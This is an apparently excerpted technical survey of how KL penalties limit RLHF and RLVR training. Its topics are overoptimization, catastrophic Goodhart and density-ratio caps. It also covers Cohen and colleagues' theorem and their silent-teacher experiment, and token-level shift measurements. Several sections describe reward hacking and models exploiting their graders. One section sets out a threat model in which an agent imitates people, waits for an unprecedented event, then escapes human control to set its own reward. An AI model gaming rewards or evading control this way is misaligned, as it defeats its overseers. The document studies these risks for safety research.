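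*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compares resets with this alternative, a fixed anchor and a penalty of β/i in round i. Resets worked better, which the paper attributes to the penalty holding the policy near a region where the reward model had already proved accurate. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) also favours resets. With a fixed anchor, the model can improve much only if the penalty is weak, and a weak penalty does not stop it from losing good answers it could once produce. With resets and sufficiently accurate training in each round, the model keeps those answers and still reaches the optimum.

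*What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons, warns that a refreshed reference no longer ties the policy to the original model's capabilities. It recommends keeping the original reference and either strengthening the penalty or stopping earlier. The advice differs because resets help a model keep good answers, whereas a safety guarantee needs a limit on how much more likely bad answers become relative to a fixed reference.

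### What the figures for open models can tell us

Current open models go through several such stages. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes supervised fine-tuning, then direct preference optimization (DPO), then RLVR. DPO trains directly on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, with no separate reward model, but it still has a reference model and a β. *WildTrace* (2026), a study of training-data detection, retrained the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 with β = 5 for DPO, then ran 450 steps of reinforcement learning from a DPO-trained checkpoint. Even a β as high as 5 doesn't give a cap on the density ratio, because the cap would depend on the range of the reward, and DPO never specifies a reward with a known range.

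Developers have an incentive to use weak penalties. *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) found that weakening the constraint generally improved scores on a chat benchmark until it became too weak. *What Broke & Why* suggests a minimum β of 0.001 for reinforcement learning. With rewards between zero and one, that gives a cap of e^1000, or about 10^434, which is too large to offer any protection. A penalty can still keep the average divergence low. In *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025), well-tuned runs with a KL constraint moved away from the reference early and then drifted only slowly. Runs without a reference were erratic. At similar divergences, a 2.8-billion-parameter model over-optimized severely while models of 1 and 6.9 billion parameters did not immediately collapse, so a KL divergence that is tolerable for one model may not be for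 another.

Anyone who wants the total divergence between a released model and its pretrained version will usually have to measure it. *Tulu 3* (2024) reports that most successful post-trained models come with little information about their data, code or recipes. The measurement is simple if both sets of weights are public. One can sample responses from the final model, compute the log probability of each whole response under both models, and subtract the pretrained model's value from the final model's. The average difference estimates the KL divergence in nats. The largest difference gives only a lower bound on the logarithm of M, the maximum density ratio, because the sample may have missed responses with larger differences.

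*Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (Kishino, Takase and colleagues, 2025) estimates the divergences between many models from differences in the probabilities they give to the same 10,000 texts. The median divergence was 0.40 bits per byte across 66 pairs of original and fine-tuned models, compared with 0.95 for random pairs of the same model type and 2.2 for random pairs across all types. Fine-tuned models were therefore typically closer to their originals than randomly paired models were to each other, even within the same type.

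But their texts averaged 972 bytes, so 0.40 bits per byte comes to about 270 nats per text. A divergence of that size puts no useful limit on rare events. The figure is probably also a poor measure of danger, because storing a model's weights at 8-bit precision, which developers do to save memory, produced a median of 0.44 bits per byte. The estimate also uses a fixed collection of texts, so it can miss a new behaviour that appears only in the model's own responses.

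### True reward falls as the divergence grows

Gao and colleagues made the classic measurement of what happens as RLHF moves a model away from its anchor. Human judgments were too expensive for the number of tests they needed, so a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model stood in for people. They used its judgments to train smaller proxy reward models, optimized policies against the proxies, and scored the results with the gold model. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas fitted the gold scores:

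best-of-n: d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: d × (a − b × ln d)

The constants a and b differ between the methods and depend on the proxy. Both curves rise and then fall, even as the proxy's score keeps rising. The best-of-n formula was chosen using values of n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000, where the divergence is about 10 nats. Larger proxies and more training data reduced the decline.

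Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n for the same improvement, so Gao and colleagues advise against using KL to compare different methods. They also noticed that a very small but well-targeted change could alter behaviour substantially while using little KL. Two policies with the same KL can also weaken the guarantee by very different amounts. Picking the best of 60,000 outputs, which uses about 10 nats, can raise the probability of a one-in-a-billion event to at most 6 in 100,000, whereas another policy with the same KL could raise it to about one half.

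The penalty did not improve the gold score at a given divergence and acted much like stopping training early, although they warn that this may depend on their settings. *What Broke & Why* describes the same symptom in current practice, with runs in which the task reward rises steadily while KL climbs and scores on held-out tests fall, typically between steps 100 and 300.

Overoptimization also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for overoptimization in reinforcement learning also fits DPO and similar methods when GPT-4's preferences replace the gold score.

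Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, study how much divergence a given amount of preference data can justify. In their model, the achievable improvement grows with the square root of the smaller of the KL budget and the logarithm of the number of comparisons. They tested the dependence on data with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, and the formula fitted well even with a third of the labels flipped at random. Doubling the data therefore justifies about 0.7 more nats of divergence, and 300,000 comparisons justify at most about 13.

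A budget of that size is sensible for average quality, but it still allows a one-in-a-billion event to become more likely than not. It is also measured from the wrong reference for a guarantee relative to human text, because these experiments used Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which had already been through post-training. Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted sampled responses instead of training a policy, so they did not test the errors that training adds.

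### How a tiny divergence can buy a huge reward

Gao's curves show true reward falling at large divergences, whereas Kwa and colleagues prove a result about very small ones, called catastrophic Goodhart. It depends on how quickly extreme rewards become rare under the anchor. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding t eventually shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential function of t.

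The construction uses a high threshold t and a constant c. It raises the total probability of outputs with a reward above t to c/t, and keeps relative probabilities the same among those outputs and among the rest. Because their rewards exceed t, the high-reward outputs together add at least about c to the average reward. The KL divergence from the anchor is at most about (c/t) × ln(1/p), where p is the anchor's probability of producing an output with a reward above t. If the reward distribution has a heavy tail, ln(1/p) grows more slowly than t, so the divergence tends to zero as t rises.

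For example, let p be 1/t³ and c be 10. At a threshold of 1,000, the construction raises the probability of extreme outputs from one in a billion to one in a hundred. The average reward rises by about 15, and the divergence is 0.15 nats. At a threshold of one million, the gain is the same but the divergence is only 0.0003 nats, while the density ratio grows from ten million to ten trillion. With a light tail, such as p = e^−t, a gain of 10 requires a divergence of about 10 nats at either threshold.

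Kwa and colleagues prove that if true utility is light-tailed, a small divergence can change its average only slightly, so almost all of the extra reward must come from error. This part of the argument does not assume that utility and error are independent. The result also applies to language models because the reward for a finished text depends only on the text, and for any distribution over finished texts, there is a token-by-token policy that produces it.

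The theorem shows that such policies exist, but not that training will produce them. Kwa and colleagues consider this outcome likely when developers fix the KL divergence at a target value. They imagine a model that can adjust the quality of its answers, how often it hacks the reward, and how severely. Once hacks earn enormous rewards, the model gains more by making them more severe and lowering answer quality than by hacking less often.

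Their evidence that real reward models have light tails comes partly from sampling. They scored 30,000 random token sequences with a reward model based on Pythia 1.4B, and 16,000 responses from Llama 2 7B-chat with the reward model Starling 7B-alpha. Both sets of scores looked roughly normal, though an outlier made Starling's scores on random sequences harder to interpret. Their automated search raised Starling's score only from an average of 0.33 to 2.24. Using the best sequence for one percent of responses would add about 0.02 to the average reward, a small gain for a shift of 13 nats. But the search covered a tiny fraction of more than 10^2000 possible sequences, and scores in other domains, such as trading profits, have heavy tails.

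A reward model can be unsafe even if its errors have light tails. In Gao's experiments, true rewards fell even though light-tailed, independent errors should have let them rise. Kwa and colleagues suspect that this happened because the outputs with the largest errors also tend to be worse. A bounded reward, such as pass or fail, avoids heavy tails, but the resulting cap is useful only if β is large enough.

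### How many tokens change

RLHF seems to change the model much less when measured token by token. In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) had Llama 2's 7-billion-parameter chat model answer 1,000 queries, always choosing its most likely token. They then checked how the pretrained model ranked each token given the same preceding text. The pretrained model ranked 77.7 percent of the tokens first and 92.2 percent among its top three. In this and two other pairs of models, between 5 and 8 percent of tokens fell outside the top three. Many of these were matters of style, such as "However" and "Thank", or belonged to refusals and safety warnings. Facts mostly came from tokens that the pretrained model also ranked first.

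Later studies found similar results. *The Imitation Game* (2026) reports that 78.9 percent of tokens kept their top rank after supervised fine-tuning on reasoning data, and 5.5 percent fell outside the top three. *Nudging* (2024) found that pretrained and aligned models disagree mostly where the pretrained model is uncertain.

These results suggest that chat models of that period drew their content largely from human text, but they do not imply a small density ratio. In a 500-token response, 6 percent is 30 tokens, and if each became ten times as likely, the whole response became 10^30 times as likely. Much of that increase would come from style, which may not matter for safety. But the differences are largest near the start of a response, where a single token can determine whether the model refuses or complies. Each model's most likely answers also almost never include a catastrophe, so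 1,000 of them cannot show whether training has made catastrophes more likely.

Lin and colleagues also found that a pretrained model can behave much like a chat model if its prompt contains a system message and three example conversations in the right style. On their tests, this method matched or beat the tuned versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 2 70B. Part of the measured shift therefore depends on the prompt. A pretrained model given only a question may continue with more questions, so it assigns a very low probability to an assistant's answer. Comparing the chat model with a pretrained model given such a prompt provides a fairer estimate of how much training changed the model's behavior.

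## Why staying close to an imitator is not staying close to people

The anchor in a KL penalty is always a model, because nobody can compute the probability that a person would write a given text. At best, the anchor is a pretrained model that predicts human writing very well. Cohen and colleagues prove that a policy can stay close to a good imitator of people without staying close to people. The gap between the policy and people can be large even when the imitator is an ideal learner with plenty of data, and it is worst in situations that the imitator's human demonstrators never faced.

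### Two small divergences and an infinite one

KL divergences do not obey the triangle inequality, so they do not add up like distances, as successive stages of training already showed. Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a choice between two outcomes. Suppose a trusted person never takes a certain action, an imitator takes it 0.5 percent of the time, and a new policy copies the imitator exactly. The policy's divergence from the imitator is zero, and the person's divergence from the imitator is 0.005 nats. But the policy's divergence from the person is infinite, because the policy sometimes does what the person never does. It would still be infinite if the imitator's probability were a thousand times smaller, so a better imitator does not solve the problem unless it is perfect.

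Staying close to an imitator does not keep a policy close to people because of the direction of the divergence. A safety guarantee needs a limit on how far the policy is from the person, averaged over what the policy does. Pretraining instead minimizes how far the person is from the model, averaged over what people write. As with TRPO, an average in this direction does little to discourage new behaviour, such as writing text that people never write.

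Suppose a person would take a catastrophic action once in a billion decisions, but the imitator assigns it a probability of one in a thousand. This error raises the imitator's average loss by only 0.001 nats per decision. A thousand recorded decisions without the action would be less than three times as likely under the true figure as under the imitator's. A 0.01-quantilizer can make an action up to 100 times as likely, so one built on the imitator could take the catastrophic action once in ten decisions, while one built on the person could take it at most once in ten million.

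KL penalties and quantilizers do not limit the density ratio between the imitator and people. Some evidence about that ratio comes from *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling* (2022), which trained small language models on a language with known probabilities, then drew 500,000 new sequences from the language and compared the models' probabilities with the true ones. The models consistently gave these sequences too little probability, and the error was worse for rarer ones. Since probabilities add up to one, the missing share must have gone to sequences that the language produces less often than the models do. Larger models may make smaller errors, but nobody can run the same test on human writing, because its true probabilities are unknown.

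Training in the other direction would require information that human text lacks. *Reverse-KL Policy Distillation* (Liu, Wei and Zimmert, 2026) studies how a student model can learn to minimize its own divergence from a teacher. In every setting the paper considers, the student sees at least the probability the teacher gave to each observed action. A language model can supply these probabilities, but human writers supply only the text. When the student sees nothing more than these probabilities, the paper's results also assume that the student's probability for any trajectory is at most a fixed multiple of the teacher's. A safety guarantee relative to people would have to establish that limit rather than assume it.

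### How a small KL budget buys reward maximization

More data eventually corrects an imitator's errors about familiar situations. The main theorem of Cohen and colleagues concerns new ones, and the argument has four steps:

1. In a new situation, a careful imitator cannot rule out actions that the person would never take, because it has too little evidence.
2. It is especially reluctant to rule out simple behaviours.
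3. Maximizing reward is simple to describe, even if it is hard to do.
4. Reinforcement learning can therefore make reward maximization nearly certain at a small cost in KL divergence.

The theorem describes an agent that alternates between acting and observing over one long life. Trusted people choose the first actions, and an imitator learns from those actions to predict what the people would do next. The people need to be trustworthy only in that they avoid the bad outcomes in question.

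The imitator uses Solomonoff induction, an idealized method of prediction that Ray Solomonoff introduced in the 1960s. It gives every model of the data that a computer program could express a starting weight of 2^(−n), where n is the program's length in bits, and updates these weights by Bayes' rule as data arrive. In this setting, a simple behaviour is one that a short program can produce.

Suppose a clerk has honestly approved 10,000 invoices, all in pounds. One model of the clerk is that he is always honest. Another is that he is honest until the first invoice in a foreign currency, and then pays himself. The second model is a longer program, so it starts with less weight, but it fits the 10,000 invoices as well as the first does. If the extra rule takes 20 bits, the second model still has about a millionth of the first one's weight when the first foreign invoice arrives.

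The proof applies this idea to every model at once. Let E be any event that has not happened before. The paper's example of an event is a history after which the agent's next action will probably send an email to the White House. Each of the imitator's models has a twin that makes the same predictions until E happens, and then predicts that the person will start to maximize reward. The twin's program is longer by at most

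Δ = K(U) + K(E) + K(v × ξ) + d bits.

Here K is the length of the shortest program that specifies a given object, U is the utility function, v is the utility that the policy has to exceed, and ξ is the probability that the imitator gave to the history so far. The constant d covers the code for a search, Bayes' rule and a few conditional statements. Until E happens, each twin predicts exactly as well as its original, so the data do not reduce its weight relative to the original. The twins together therefore hold at least 2^−Δ of the imitator's total weight, so the imitator gives any sequence of actions at least 2^−Δ times the probability that the reward-maximizing policy gives it.

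The KL divergence of that policy from the imitator is then at most Δ × ln 2 nats. (The theorem as printed divides by ln 2, which gives a looser limit.) If Δ is 20 bits, the limit is 13.9 nats. This is a total for the rest of the policy's life, and the policy can maximize reward that whole time. Spread over a million tokens, it comes to 0.000014 nats per token, which would look negligible on a training curve.

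The result does not depend on how safe the demonstrators are. It is dangerous if the reward differs from what the designers want. Cohen and colleagues consider an agent in the real world that might get the maximum reward forever by escaping human control and setting its own reward. They think it fairly plausible that only unsafe strategies like this one achieve near-maximal reward permanently. The utility function just adds up rewards, so its program is very short.

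An agent whose goal is not urgent can also wait. It can imitate people without using any of its KL budget until something new happens, and then use the whole budget to stop imitating them.

A stricter measure of distance would not fix this. In the proof, no sequence of actions is more than 2^Δ times as likely under the reward maximizer as under the imitator, which limits the density ratio as well as the KL divergence. A cap of about a million on the density ratio therefore permits a switch that requires 20 bits, and a quantilizer over the imitator has the same weakness. Total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any event, is worse. Cohen and colleagues show that under a limit on this distance, the best policy raises the probability only of reward-optimal actions, even if the imitator is a perfect copy of the person.

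K(v × ξ) is the hardest term to interpret because ξ is a tiny number that could take a long program to specify. But v can be any amount of utility below the maximum, so we can choose v to make the product a short binary number. The length of the program that specifies the product then grows slowly, roughly with the logarithm of the history's length.

### Why more human data barely helps

One might hope to allow larger KL budgets as the imitator learns from more people. In the theorem, more data mainly makes simple events more likely to have happened already, so an event that is still new takes longer to describe. Cohen and colleagues ask the reader to compare the simplest unprecedented event of their past month with that of their second month of life.

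Their Proposition 2 shows that this helps little, because the complexity of the simplest event that has yet to happen grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. The proof uses the fact that every time step is unprecedented when it arrives, and that some very large numbers have very short descriptions. For example, an agent that has run for 987 million steps can wait for step one billion, which a program can specify as 10^9.

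Powers of ten show how slowly the safe budget grows, because describing the next one mostly requires describing its exponent. Going from a million steps of experience to a trillion doubles the exponent, which adds about one bit to the description and 0.7 nats to the safe budget. The agent might have to wait up to nine times as long as it has already run to reach the next power of ten, and the proposition itself sets no limit on the wait. In practice, it would rarely need to wait for a power of ten, because other new events are common. Cohen and colleagues give the example of self-driving cars, which keep meeting unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

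This weakens the argument from human-like plans in the case of takeover, where it matters most. Nobody has ever had a reliable chance to take control of all humanity, so no text records what a person did with one. In the argument, this absence counts as evidence that takeover is not typical of humans. But it also means an imitator has no direct evidence about how people would act in that situation and has to extrapolate.

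### The silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues tested part of their argument on the pretrained version of Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model. A reinforcement learning agent wrote the teacher's lines in a conversation, and Mixtral wrote the student's. After each student reply, a small classifier scored how positive it sounded, from zero to one, and that score was the agent's reward. The conversation ended after 256 tokens. They also used Mixtral as the imitator and measured the agent's KL divergence from it.

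They first tried the standard method, a fixed penalty on KL divergence at each token, but could not find a strength that worked. Once the agent discovered a rewarding strategy, the reward outweighed the penalty. When they raised the penalty enough to prevent this, the agent learned nothing. They therefore designed a policy that cannot exceed a total KL budget for the whole conversation, and increased the budget gradually during training. They trained three agents with a budget of 20 nats and four with a budget of 10, then discarded one of the four because it got much less reward than the others.

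The agents with a budget of 20 nats learned to say nothing. When the teacher's line is empty, the reply tends to be empty too, and the classifier scores an empty reply as neutral, for a reward of 0.5. Silent turns are also short, so more of them fit into 256 tokens. These agents also switched from double to single line spacing to fit in more turns. A budget of 10 nats was too small for agents to change the spacing or stay silent reliably, but they used almost all of it to move towards silence, with moderate success.

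Both groups used much of their budget on the first few replies. After several silent turns, Mixtral itself assigns a high probability to more silence, so staying silent uses almost none of the budget. The policy in the theorem likewise uses budget once to switch to a simple behaviour, then almost none to continue it.

The researchers then trained the agents further on conversations of 512 tokens with the same total budgets, which halved the average KL per token. Even so, the share of empty replies stayed about the same for the 10-nat agents and rose for the 20-nat agents. A developer who reports only the KL per token could therefore miss a complete change in behaviour that happened early in an episode.

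GPT-3.5-turbo compared pairs of transcripts and usually rated the less optimized teacher better. It rated Mixtral's teacher better than the 20-nat agents in 89 percent of comparisons and better than the 10-nat agents in 85 percent. It rated the 10-nat agents better than the 20-nat agents in 82 percent. It also rated Mixtral's teacher more complex or unpredictable than the 20-nat agents in 96 percent of comparisons and than the 10-nat agents in 71 percent.

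Cohen and colleagues argue that these agents differ more from people than from Mixtral. If a policy always does something and its divergence from the imitator is at most 10 nats, the imitator must do it at least once in about 22,000 tries, because e^10 is about 22,000. They find it implausible that even one in 22,000 training conversations has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing in response to remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you." So the agent's divergence from the process that produced the data is probably above 10 nats, although its divergence from Mixtral is not.

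This is a reasonable guess, but the numbers support it less firmly than they seem to. The one in 22,000 figure holds only for something the policy always does, and the 10-nat agents fell silent only some of the time. If a policy goes silent in half of its conversations, a budget of 10 nats allows for an imitator that does so only once in about two billion. The 20-nat agents were silent more reliably, but e^20 is about 485 million, and it is much harder to be confident that silent teachers are rarer than one in 485 million in human text. Internet transcripts may contain blank turns because of formatting errors, for example. The researchers did not count such conversations in any corpus.

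### How much carries over to real models

The experiment supports the claim that a small KL budget can redirect an imitator to a simple and unhelpful behaviour. As Cohen and colleagues acknowledge, it does not show that maximizing reward is simple. Silence was probably the best strategy for this reward, and silence is simple, but another reward could have a complicated best strategy. The conversation also did not begin in an unprecedented situation, since text contains many conversations between teachers and students. The harm was mild, because the student only received silence, which would probably seem condescending.

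The theorem has the opposite limitation. It covers reward maximization and new situations, but only for an imitator that uses Solomonoff induction, which nobody can build. The paper argues that the result still matters because Solomonoff induction is a formal version of extremely careful and open-minded reasoning, so its failure should make us worry about learning systems as they become more careful and open-minded. The paper also cites Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, who has argued that neural networks generalize well because they approximate a preference for short programs.

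Researchers disagree about whether language models can be compared to Solomonoff induction. *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025) defends the comparison, and *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) rejects it. Sterkenburg, in *Solomonoff induction* (2026), doubts that it means much. Program length depends on the programming language, and for any computable prediction method, there is a language in which the method counts as an approximation of Solomonoff induction. Any real method also lacks Solomonoff induction's one distinctive virtue, universal reliability, and has its own biases, which researchers have to study directly.

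This objection affects the size of Δ. A reward maximizer might take 20 extra bits (13.9 nats) in one language and 1,000 (693 nats) in another. The theorem gives no figure for a particular neural network. Finding one would require measuring how much probability the network assigns to reward-maximizing behaviour in new situations.

The proof and real networks also differ in running time. The policy in the proof searches through possible policies for as long as it needs, and even a short program can take longer than the age of the universe to finish. A network that does a fixed amount of computation per token cannot run such a search, so it can give substantial probability to clever strategies only if it can work them out, at least roughly. Staying silent needs no working out, which may be why it emerged so easily in the experiment. If this is right, the problem should grow as pretrained models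 get better at planning. Cohen and colleagues judged the systems of the time too weak to show the predicted failure precisely.

Cohen and Hutter, two of the paper's authors, have also argued against a similar-sounding claim by the AI researcher David Krueger. He suggested that "do X optimally" is often a simpler idea than "do X as a human would", so an imitator might learn the optimal version and seize power. They answer that an imitator has to explain all of its data, and that a model in which people behave like people in most contexts but like perfect optimizers in a few is cumbersome. They add that even very thorough human effort looks nothing like taking over the world.

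The two positions are compatible because pure imitation could be safe even if reinforcement learning with a KL penalty towards the same imitator is not. A cumbersome model has a low weight, perhaps one in a million, so an imitator that only samples from its predictions will rarely act on it. Reinforcement learning can turn that small chance into near-certainty with a KL divergence of only about 14 nats from the imitator. For both positions to hold, Δ must be large enough to make sampling safe but small enough for the KL penalty to permit this switch.

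On the forum LessWrong, one reader of the paper by Cohen and colleagues argued that if an agent can extrapolate from past rewards to a new situation, an imitator can probably extrapolate normal behaviour there too. Another replied that reward extends further than imitation, since people would gladly reward an AI for curing malaria even if the cure involved steps that no person would think of taking. The reply seems right for goals that we can recognize but do not know how to reach, and developers most want reinforcement learning for those tasks.

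A third reader compared the result to adversarial examples, the small changes to an image that fool a classifier, and suggested applying the KL penalty at several scales, so that the policy's output would have to look normal both token by token and in a high-level summary. Similarly, a commenter in *How load bearing is KL divergence from a known good base*, another forum discussion, argues that a KL penalty mostly keeps sentences natural and does little to restrain long-term plans, so a model can write beautiful paragraphs that lead to blatant reward hacking. The post itself is more hopeful and argues that methods which limit each change to a policy make wildly unexpected strategies less likely, unless similar ones have already succeeded. This fits training, which proceeds in small steps, but the silent teachers also emerged gradually, and under a hard limit on total KL.

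### Later tests of KL penalties

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B against a judge model and scored the results with a stronger judge. It found similar reward hacking with KL penalty weights of 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1, and with no penalty. These experiments did not test the claim about unprecedented events.

*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) shows that a strong enough KL penalty can stop a model from exploiting its grader. Without a penalty, the model did so in 49.8 percent of cases when the prompt cast it as a programmer, as in training. A strong penalty reduced this to zero, but accuracy stayed within three points of the untrained model's, so training had achieved little. The paper's own method, also a KL penalty, penalizes outputs that the initial model's default persona rarely produces. It suppressed the exploit while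 keeping the gains in accuracy, so the choice of reference can matter as much as the strength of the penalty. But the exploit was a known one that the default persona rarely used, whereas the theorem concerns behaviour that the imitator has no evidence to exclude.

A KL penalty can also preserve the reference model's faults. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) studied training in which a flawed check accepts both correct answers and hacks. In one experiment, training without a penalty made hacks a smaller share of the accepted answers. Raising the penalty weight to 0.3 removed this benefit and cut accuracy from 97.8 to 82.1 percent, because the penalty pulled the model back towards the mix of correct answers and hacks it started with. A KL penalty helps here only if that mix is better than the one the model would reach without the penalty.

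Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the ordinary imitator with one that asks for help when it is uncertain. Cohen's later paper with Ebtekar, *Golden Handcuffs Make Safer AI Agents* (2026), offers a different remedy for novel strategies. Its agent treats very negative rewards as possible, although the real ones never fall below zero. After a long run of good rewards, the agent becomes averse to untried strategies, and it hands control to a safe mentor when its predicted reward falls too low.

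*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that some recent work omits the KL penalty that Cohen and colleagues criticize, and cites the reports on GLM-4.5 and Olmo 3. Without the penalty, the training objective doesn't even limit how far the policy moves from the imitator.

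## Measuring the shift from reasoning training

Reasoning training with RLVR often has a very weak KL penalty or none at all, which could let it move models much further from human text than RLHF does. On most tokens, a model makes almost the same predictions before and after RLVR, but the safety guarantee depends on the probability of whole trajectories. Over thousands of tokens, changing the predictions for a few tokens in every hundred can shift that probability enormously.

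### What a checked reward changes

The checked reward in RLVR usually takes only two values, unlike the learned score in RLHF. *Beyond Normalization* (2026) uses 1 for correct answers and 0 for incorrect ones, while *Adaptive Entropy-Sparing for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) uses 1 and −1. A two-valued reward has no heavy tail, but the cap on the density ratio depends on the reward's scale. At β = 0.1, the cap is e^10 with rewards of 0 and 1 but e^20 with rewards of −1 and 1, so readers can't calculate the cap from a published β without the reward scale.

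At the small values of β common in RLVR, this cap is far too high to matter, and the effective limit is 1/p, where p is the starting model's success rate on the problem. If p is 10 percent and rewards are zero and one, the exact optimum at β = 0.1 already makes each correct answer just under ten times as likely. Weakening the penalty further barely changes the optimum, which is then almost the same as success conditioning.

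If the KL penalty is removed altogether, every policy that always passes the check gets the same reward, however strange its answers are. A model that keeps its old mix of correct solutions scores the same as one that always writes the same bizarre correct solution. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that, among these policies, a KL penalty favours the success-conditioned one, which keeps the old mix. Without the penalty, how close the model stays to its starting point depends on the training process.

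RLVR also produces long trajectories. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a pretrained model, on mathematics and tested it on the AIME, a difficult American competition for school students. Its average response grew from 3,248 to 6,504 tokens, so small shifts per token can add up over twice as many tokens.

### Which recipes keep the KL penalty

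Most recipes build on group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples a group of responses to each question and raises the probability of those that score above the group's average. DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1 with a version that includes a KL penalty towards the starting model, according to *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*. *Scaling Up RL* also kept a KL penalty, but periodically changed the reference model. In 2025, other developers dropped the penalty from their recipes, including DAPO, a widely used variant of GRPO, and those for GLM-4.5 and Olmo 3. They argued that it is unnecessarily conservative for long chains of reasoning.

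Recipes that keep the penalty often make it very weak. *Tandem Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) tested its setup's documented default of β = 0.001, using the model from before reinforcement learning as the anchor. The trained model did as well on its own as one trained without a penalty, but its reasoning was no easier for the anchor to follow or take over. Raising β to 0.1 brought the trained model's text closest to what the anchor would predict, but cut the model's accuracy by more than five percentage points. A developer competing on benchmark scores has little reason to accept that loss.

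*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) points out that even an effective penalty limits how much a policy changes but not the direction of the change. The penalty therefore does not distinguish a better solution from one that fools the check.

GRPO and DAPO also use clipping, which keeps training stable but doesn't usefully limit the total shift from the pretrained model. Once a token in a successful response has become sufficiently more likely than it was at the start of a training step, the algorithm stops pushing its probability up. DAPO's usual limit is a factor of 1.28. But the next step starts from the new probability, so 200 steps could together raise a token's probability by a factor of about 10^21, even if every step respected the limit.

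### How few predictions change

The most detailed measurements come from *Sparse but Critical* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team. The researchers compared the pretrained model Qwen2.5-32B with two versions trained by reinforcement learning, one with DAPO and one with SimpleRL, a more tightly constrained GRPO recipe. Each trained model wrote 32 responses to every problem in the 2024 AIME. At each position in these responses, the researchers gave the pretrained and trained models the same preceding text and compared their predictions for the next token.

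They measured the shift with Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence, which averages the KL divergences of the two distributions from their midpoint. It runs from zero for identical predictions to ln 2, about 0.69, for predictions that don't overlap at all. It was close to zero at more than 83 percent of positions for DAPO and more than 98 percent for SimpleRL. The differences were largest near the start of a response and rose slightly again near the end.

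Where the predictions did differ, training mostly reordered tokens that the pretrained model already ranked highly. At positions with a divergence above 0.1, the trained model's top token was among the pretrained model's top three more than 80 percent of the time for DAPO and more than 90 percent for SimpleRL. Lists of the two or more most likely tokens from the trained and pretrained models typically overlapped by more than 80 percent for SimpleRL and slightly less for DAPO. Only about 5 percent of DAPO's top tokens at these positions had a probability below 1 percent under the pretrained model, and almost none of SimpleRL's did.

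Supervised fine-tuning changed the model's predictions far more than reinforcement learning did. When the researchers fine-tuned the same pretrained model on 42,000 examples of reasoning distilled from DeepSeek-R1, its predictions shifted at many more positions, throughout the response, and the training more often promoted tokens that had been unlikely. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) likewise found consistently lower KL divergence from the original model after reinforcement learning than after supervised fine-tuning. If a reasoning model goes through both stages, measuring only the reinforcement learning could miss most of the shift.

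However, JS divergence is a poor measure of changes in rare events. If training raises a token's probability from one in a billion to one in a thousand, the divergence increases by only about 0.0003, which would count as almost no change. A token's probability can even rise from zero to 25 percent without the divergence reaching 0.1. The main analysis also dropped each model's less likely tokens before comparing the distributions. Checks on fuller distributions found the same sparse pattern, but none of these results puts a useful limit on how much more likely a very rare token has become.

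### Swapping tokens between models

The Qwen researchers next tested whether the few changed predictions account for the trained model's better results. They let the pretrained model write a response but took the next token from the trained model wherever the two models' predictions differed by more than a threshold. They also did the reverse, inserting the pretrained model's tokens into the trained model's responses. The table gives the approximate number of swaps per response needed to reach the other model's accuracy, counting only swaps that changed the token.

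| Test | Training recipe | Tokens inserted from | Tokens changed | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | SimpleRL | Trained model | 38 (3.9%) | 8.2% | over 25% |
| AIME 2024 | SimpleRL | Pretrained model | 29 (5.0%) | 25.5% | under 8.3% |
| AIME 2024 | DAPO | Trained model | 280 (7.8%) | 8.2% | over 44% |
| AIME 2024 | DAPO | Pretrained model | 173 (10.1%) | 44.8% | under 8.5% |
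| AIME 2025 | SimpleRL | Trained model | 13 (1.5%) | 5.3% | over 14% |
| AIME 2025 | SimpleRL | Pretrained model | 31 (4.7%) | 12.7% | under 4% |
| AIME 2025 | DAPO | Trained model | 230 (6.5%) | 5% | over 33% |
| AIME 2025 | DAPO | Pretrained model | 181 (9.9%) | 32% | under 4.5% |

Accuracy rose or fell gradually with the number of swaps, so no single token was decisive. Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern with Qwen3-4B-Base. They generated responses with the pretrained model, substituting the trained model's token only where the two models' most likely tokens differed, about 4 percent of positions. This recovered 90.5 percent of the improvement on 120 AIME problems and produced responses almost as long as the trained model's. Making the pretrained model begin with "Alright" was enough on its own to recover 35 percent of the improvement.

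The opening of an answer can matter even more. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) made the pretrained Olmo-3-7B start its answers with a full stop, a blank line and "Okay". Its accuracy on 500 mathematics problems rose from 42 to 78 percent, compared with 75 percent for a version trained by reinforcement learning. They also found that reinforcement learning changed the model's predictions most at the first two tokens. After that, the two models' predictions largely agreed when given the same text.

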